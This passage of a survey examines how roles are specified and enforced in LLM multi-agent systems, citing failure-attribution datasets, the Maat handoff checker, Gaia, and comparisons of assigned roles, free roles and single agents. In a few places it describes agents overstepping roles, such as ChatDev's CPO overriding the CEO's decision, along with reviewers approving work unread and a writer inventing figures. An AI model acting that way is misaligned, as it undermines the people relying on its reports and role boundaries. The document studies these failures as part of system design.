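The methods were much better than chance at naming the agent but hardly better than chance at finding the step. Naming the agent is easier partly because an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In one system, all three identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, which may be enough for a designer to decide which agent's role to examine first.

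*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces how an error spreads from one step to the next, and finds the step responsible for a failure more accurately than earlier methods on the same dataset. But every method it tested was still much worse at finding the responsible step than the responsible agent.

Researchers also now have much more data, including Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs described in *ReCast* (2026). Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know which agent and step caused the failure. Some runs still have more than one defensible answer, and the dataset accepts several for these (*DeFA*, 2026).

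This scheme handles responsibility gaps poorly. In the phone login, either a correct username in the supervisor's instruction or a warning from the phone agent would have prevented the failure. The supervisor therefore gets the blame under the earliest-error rule, although only the phone agent had read the documentation. Blaming either agent would not show the designer that a duty was missing from both prompts. Inserted errors do not solve this problem because each belongs to a particular agent, unlike a duty that the designer forgot to assign.

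## How roles are written and enforced, and whether assigning them helps

When a duty belongs to no agent, the designer has to assign it, usually by adding a line to a prompt. Some prompts give an agent little more than a job title, while stricter systems use software to block actions outside a role. Assigned roles do not clearly improve the work. In one large comparison, dividing tasks among agents raised scores by up to 81 percent in financial analysis and lowered them by up to 70 percent in a planning game. Several other apparent effects of roles may come from differences in the information the agents had.

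### From job titles to written procedures

A persona is the loosest kind of role. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025), for example, a persona consists of a name, gender, age, occupation, pronouns, personality traits and personal values. This description can change an agent's style and perhaps its choices, but it doesn't specify what work the agent should do.

A functional label is slightly more informative. *ExRole* (2026) includes a comparison team of a planner, a solver and a verifier, and its prompt introduces each role as the agent's "functional bias". The agents also see the team's recent history, a shared message board and the exact search queries the team has already used. The list of queries probably does more than the word "planner" to prevent repeated searches, because it gives the agents information they would otherwise lack.

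Another approach is to describe the output. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), some workers get a role and must produce "the best partial answer for that role", while others get a task and a deliverable and must return only that deliverable. The deliverable is easier to check, because it is easy to see whether a list of three dates is incomplete but hard to judge whether an agent has given the best partial answer for a historian.

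MetaGPT (2023) adds written procedures modeled on standard operating procedures, the fixed routines companies follow for recurring work. Each project goes through requirements, design, programming and testing. The product manager hands a requirements document to the architect, who hands a design to the next role. Fixed headings in these documents make omissions easier to notice, but an architect can fill in every heading and still misunderstand the requirements. The documents may partly explain why MetaGPT had fewer coordination failures than ChatDev, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

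The delegations in Anthropic's 2025 research system were even stricter, stating a goal, an output format, tools and limits. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives. For customer replies, it suggests having the verifier check claims against the product documentation, compare the tone with the company's guidelines, and confirm that the reply covers every issue the customer raised.

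The same guidance recommends dividing work by the information each agent needs rather than by type of work. One agent might then write both a feature and its tests, because both require knowledge of the same code. ChatDev, by contrast, separates programming from testing.

Some frameworks now keep the division of work outside the prompts. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service and Amazon's Strands let developers define workflows separately from the agents. Developers can then set the order of handoffs in software instead of relying on an agent to follow an instruction in its prompt.

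### Permissions and automatic checks

*Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) describes role prompts as functions and duties written in prose "with nothing to make them bind". Tool permissions do enforce roles. If only HyperAgent's Editor can change files, the Navigator can propose a fix but cannot apply it.

However, permissions cannot make an agent do its job. A reviewer with read-only access can still approve a file without reading it. Permissions also have little effect on conversation, so they would not stop ChatDev's CPO from arguing the CEO out of a decision.

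Software can also check what passes between agents. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, describes a product from her own company that compares each handoff with a list of rules and approved facts, such as price limits, customer identities and required fields. It does not use a language model. In a demonstration, a pricing agent gave a 40 percent discount although the contract allowed only 10 percent. The arithmetic was correct, so without Maat the next agent issued the invoice. With Maat, the handoff failed the check and the invoice was not issued.

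Elina tested Maat in 522 trials of six simulated workflows, including hospital triage and insurance claims. The agents all used Claude Haiku 4.5, and many runs contained deliberate errors in the data. Maat stopped 94 runs:

| Reason for stopping | Runs |
|---|---|
| The deliberate error | 45 |
| Another genuine error | 13 |
| A case that an agent rightly could not decide | 1 |
| False alarm | 35 |

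Most of the false alarms came from a setting that carried over from earlier trials and made the checks too strict. In eight cases, Maat rejected an answer that was correctly empty, such as the allergy list of a patient without allergies.

Elina first compared only the runs that Maat let finish or stopped for a genuine error. Scores were 7.7 to 29.1 percent higher than without Maat in five workflows and about the same in software development, which indicates what such checks could achieve with correct rules. When she counted false alarms as failed work, which is closer to how the checks performed in practice, four of the six workflows did worse with Maat than without it. She later fixed the faults but had not yet repeated the live runs.

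One of Maat's seven checks tests whether agents keep to their roles, but Elina acknowledges that the evidence for it is limited. Most of the successful checks concerned data, such as an insurance payout of €1,310 that should have been €810. Overstepping a role is harder to capture in a fixed rule, because software would have to recognize a decision in ordinary prose to detect that a CPO has made the CEO's decision. By contrast, the rule against ordering with unread messages, used in the tests with shared orders, was easy to automate because software can count unread messages without understanding them.

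### Roles in older agent engineering

Engineers were designing systems of software agents long before language models. Gaia, a method that Michael Wooldridge, Nicholas Jennings and David Kinny published in 2000, describes each role in four parts. The right-hand column shows each part for an agent that reviews research briefings.

| Part of the role | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | What the role must bring about, and what it must never allow | Every draft gets a verdict, and no draft with an unchecked figure gets approval |
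| Permissions | What information the role may read, change or create | It may read drafts and sources but not change them |
| Activities | Work that the role does alone | It compares each figure with its source |
| Protocols | Exchanges with other roles | It receives a draft from the writer and returns a verdict with reasons |

Role prompts for language models often leave out interaction protocols. In *Towards Engineering LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Systems*, Asici, Gürcan and Kardas found little evidence that frameworks such as AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain and MetaGPT build on methods like Gaia. Developers mostly rely on templates and on trial and error, and a small change to one prompt can affect the whole system unpredictably.

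Asici and colleagues list ten ways to specify a role, from ordinary language through diagrams and program code to mathematical languages that allow proofs. Systems of language model agents use only ordinary language, the least exact of the ten. Asici and colleagues recommend writing the role in a more precise form and then translating it into a prompt.

More precision would not solve every problem, because a designer who never considered what to do about conflicting sources will leave it out of a formula as easily as out of a sentence. A template with a blank space for each decision could help more, because the designer would at least notice the blank. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov propose something similar, a specification that covers who may send messages to whom, who decides each kind of question, when work stops and what happens if an agent does not respond. Two systems can have identical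 message routes and still differ in who makes the final decision.

The older methods did not guarantee enforcement either. Asici and colleagues say that Gaia uses roles only to analyze a system, so the roles may have no counterpart in the finished program. They propose keeping each role as an object in the running software, with its own data and permitted actions, and generating the agent's prompt from that object. They have not yet tested whether this reduces failures.

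### A research pipeline with vague and clear roles

The following example is invented. A town council wants a two-page briefing on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The first version of the system has three prompts:

- Researcher: "You are an expert researcher. Find relevant information."
- Writer: "You are a skilled writer. Write an accurate, readable briefing."
- Reviewer: "You are a meticulous editor. Make sure the briefing is excellent."

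The Writer must be accurate and the Reviewer must ensure excellence, so each could expect the other to check the figures against their sources. If the Researcher did not supply the price of a charging station, the Writer might search for it, ask for it or make it up. The prompts also do not specify who chooses between two estimates of battery life, or who asks the council whether it wants to replace school buses as well.

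A revised version divides the work like this:

| Work | Does it | Checks it | Has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying the request | Researcher | Reviewer | Council |
| Finding figures | Researcher | Reviewer | Researcher, on when to stop searching |
| Handling conflicting sources | Researcher | Reviewer | Researcher, on which figure to use |
| Writing the briefing | Writer | Reviewer | Writer, on structure and wording |
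| Approving the briefing | Reviewer | Software | Reviewer, or a council employee after two rejections |

Under this division, the Reviewer can reject a briefing because the Researcher gave no reason for choosing a figure, but not because the Reviewer would have chosen the other one. Without that limit, both agents could claim the right to choose the figure.

Each line added to the prompts addresses a failure described in earlier sections, and each has a cost:

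| Added line | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher: ask the council about unclear points before searching | No agent asks for clarification | A delay and some unnecessary questions |
| Researcher: give the source of every figure, and explain any choice between sources | Information disappears at the handoff, or nobody has authority over a conflict | Longer handoffs |
| Writer: request missing facts from the Researcher | Overstepping and duplicated searches | An extra exchange for each missing fact |
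| Reviewer: open the source of every figure and compare | Superficial checking | At least one step per figure |
| All: report any instruction that you cannot carry out | Silent failure, as in the phone login | Interruptions, sometimes over trivial matters |
| Reviewer: approve or reject each draft, and refer it to a council employee after two rejections | Ending too early or revising forever | Staff time |

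Software can enforce some of these lines. Only the Researcher needs a search tool, and only the Reviewer's approval should release the briefing. A check at the handoff could reject any figure without a source, but it could not easily verify that the source supports the figure, so the Reviewer still has to read the source. Taking away the Writer's search tool prevents duplicated searches, but the Writer could still invent a price.

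Of the additions, checking sources probably lengthens the run the most. Suppose the first version took 40 steps and the briefing contains 20 figures. At one step per figure, checking them all makes the run 50 percent longer. Checking only the six figures the recommendation depends on adds 15 percent, but errors elsewhere may get through. The council could test which lines are worth keeping by removing them one at a time and running the system on the same requests.

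### Assigned roles in large groups of agents

There is little direct evidence on whether such specifications improve results. Rewriting ChatDev's role prompts produced a modest gain, but the new prompts also contained better instructions for checking. Anthropic varied the roles in a much larger project, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. It used three prompts:

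- The basic prompt asked the agents to form teams and work together.
- Another listed the types of team to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- A third made one agent CEO and required the others to take assignments from it.

The three prompts made little difference. All of them led to bad games that did not run at human speed and had incomprehensible interfaces. A test in which every version fails is unlikely to reveal a modest benefit, and Anthropic published no separate figures for each prompt. Assigned teams might have helped if the agents had been closer to producing a good game.

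The choice of model had a much more visible effect. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still completed most of their changes.

Anthropic also compared two ways of searching 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. In one, Anthropic assigned each agent a part of the code to search. In the other, 45 agents chose where to look, discussed their work on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each finding was new and valid.

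| Mythos Preview agents | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| With assigned places to search | 21 | 6.5 million | About 310,000 |
| Free to choose | 266 | 27 million | About 100,000 |

The free agents' advantage is smaller than it looks. The assigned agents were told to concentrate on the core code, but about half of the flaws the free agents found were outside it. Dividing all 27 million tokens by the number of flaws they found in the core code gives about 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable there.

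Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary because both found only 12 of the same flaws. Those 12 were less than 5 percent of the flaws the free agents found, but 57 percent of those the assigned agents found. Using both methods would have yielded only nine flaws beyond the free agents' 266.

The free agents built their own tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, which suggests that useful roles can develop without a designer. But they also had a forum, peer review and more time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing their own work. The assigned agents were also restricted in where they searched rather than in what kind of work they did, so they would miss flaws outside those areas whatever their roles.

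### Roles that agents choose for themselves

Riedl tested whether agents develop complementary roles when they cannot communicate. Ten agents each guess a number, and the sum must match a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 500 and every agent guesses 40, for a total of 400. If they all then move to 60, the total is 600. The group can keep jumping past the target unless some agents change their guesses less than others.

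Each of three conditions had 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The first gave agents only the rules of the game, the second added personas, and the third also added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Personas made the agents differ more consistently from one another. The instruction increased these differences and made the agents' guesses more complementary.

However, success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A further analysis suggests the extra instruction may have helped indirectly by making the agents' contributions fit together, but this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). Riedl also found that Qwen3, a reasoning model, sometimes got stuck in endless reasoning about the game and the group's feedback. Making agents different is evidently not enough to make a group succeed. None of the agents had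 a separate duty, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about roles that divide up real work.

*TeamLLM* (2026) provides better evidence that assigning roles helps. Removing the roles while keeping the same number of models consistently lowered performance, although the team without roles still did better than the baseline. The scoring rewarded original and elaborate ideas, among other things, so different perspectives were useful. The same benefit may not apply to the bus briefing, where the agents need to agree on the correct figures.

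*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) presents the strongest case against assigned roles. It compared several ways of organizing agents in more than 20,000 runs. An AI judge scored the results from 0.25 to 1 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness.

| How agents get their roles | 8 agents, GPT-4.1 mini | 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinator assigns them | 0.640 | 0.767 |
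| Agents take turns and choose after reading the work so far | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Agents announce their intentions, then all choose at once | 0.510 | No figure |
| Agents choose at once, knowing only the roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 | No figure |

Dochkina concludes that designers should not assign roles in advance. But the two best methods differed in what agents could see as well as in who chose the roles. The agents that took turns could read the finished work of those before them, while the coordinator's agents worked at the same time and could not. Agents that chose their own roles without seeing one another's work did worst, partly because they duplicated roles. Seeing finished work could therefore explain the results at least as well as choosing roles could. A fairer test would assign roles in advance and still let the agents take turns.

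Dochkina also compared fixed and free roles more directly, and the differences were small. Free roles raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered that of GLM-5, an open model, from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina interprets this as evidence that models benefit from free roles only above a threshold of ability. Two models are too few to establish a threshold, and all the tasks were artificial. Still, fixed roles plausibly help a model that cannot judge when its contribution is unnecessary. GLM-5 agents chose to sit out 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for Claude agents.

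### Teams compared with a single agent

Dividing labor among agents is worthwhile only if the team also does better than one agent with the same resources. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Some teams had an orchestrator, some discussed the problem among themselves, some did both, and in others the agents worked independently. Each team was limited to the same total number of steps as the single agent.

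| Task | Teams compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57 to 81 percent better |
| Web research | 35 percent worse with independent agents, 9 percent better with discussion |
| Common business tasks | 11 percent worse to 6 percent better |
| Command-line tasks | 19 percent worse with an orchestrator, 2 percent better with independent agents |
| Software repair | 2 to 15 percent worse |
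| Planning in Minecraft | 39 to 70 percent worse |

The percentages are relative to the single agent's score. In financial analysis, for instance, a team with an orchestrator scored 0.631, while a single agent scored 0.349. The team's agents could investigate separate sources, such as news and company filings, at the same time.

One Minecraft task shows why teams can fail even when their roles are clear. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. A team split the work into three roles that did not overlap, with one agent researching the recipe, one checking what materials were available and one making the wall. The first two roles were unnecessary because looking up the recipe took a single step and every agent could already see the materials.

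Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Single agents have since become much stronger, so if this pattern still holds, teams may now be worthwhile for fewer of these tasks. But newer models also coordinate better. The study varied who communicated with whom, not how the roles were written, so it cannot show whether better role descriptions would have helped the weaker teams.

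Specialists also helped little in forecasting. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had Claude Opus 4.6 agents predict the outcomes of 100 betting-market questions. Every agent had the same tools, and none could search the web. They graded the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and always predicting 50 percent would score 0.25.

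| Structure | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Three independent agents, with their forecasts averaged | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
| Agents that criticize one another's forecasts | 0.170 | $0.23 |
| Agents that revise until they agree | 0.181 | $0.10 |

No two structures differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons. The specialists cost about three times as much as the independent agents, but the two structures' scores differed by only 0.0002 on the 94 questions that all five structures answered. The specialists may have had little to specialize in, because every agent had the same tools and none could search the web.

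Part of a team's apparent advantage may come from using more computation, as with Anthropic's research system. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, single agents did better than teams on questions that require several linked facts when both had the same number of thinking tokens. *Beyond Division of Labor* cites an experiment that kept the number of model calls equal. A team of a planner, an executor and a critic did no better than a single agent, even after the researchers had optimized both.

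### Strict roles, flexible roles or one agent

Strict roles make it easier to trace a decision and to replace an agent that stops working. *Role-based Cooperation*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists both benefits, but also notes that the agents need to communicate more. For accountability, a role has to cover decisions as well as tasks. If two agents can both approve payments, it's impossible to tell from their job titles alone which one should have stopped a bad payment.

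Dochkina's main argument for flexibility is that people need time and training to change jobs, while a language model can switch from architect to analyst immediately. Fixed roles would impose a human limitation on agents that do not have it. This is a good objection to assigning roles for specialization, at least when all the agents run on the same model.

When roles are separated as a safeguard, an agent's ability to do both jobs is not a reason to combine them. An example is a system in which one agent requests a payment and another approves it.

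*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that one agent can often replace the whole team. If all the agents use the same model and can see the same history, a single agent could adopt each role's prompt in turn. The model would then receive the same text at every step as it would in the team, so it would have the same probability of producing each possible reply.

The single agent could also need less computation. If a history of 10,000 tokens is followed by three turns that each add 1,000, three separate agents have to read 10,000, 11,000 and 12,000 tokens, or 33,000 in total. A single agent that keeps its earlier processing reads the first 10,000 once and then only the two additions that follow, or 12,000 in total. Both arrangements also generate 3,000 tokens. The saving disappears if the agents' histories have nothing in common, because there is then no earlier processing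 to reuse.

The argument depends on the shared history, but many teams exist to keep information separate between agents. A reviewer that has not read the programmer's reasoning may be less likely to share the programmer's mistaken assumptions. Separate agents can also work in parallel, use different models and hold different permissions. If a team's roles provide none of these benefits, a single agent could probably do the same work for less money.

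For the bus briefing, this suggests using two agents instead of three. The Researcher could also write the briefing, since it has already read the sources and they couldn't be lost in a handoff. The Reviewer should stay separate, with its own record and no permission to edit the text. The council would no longer need the rule about requesting missing facts, but it would still need the rule requiring the Reviewer to open every source.
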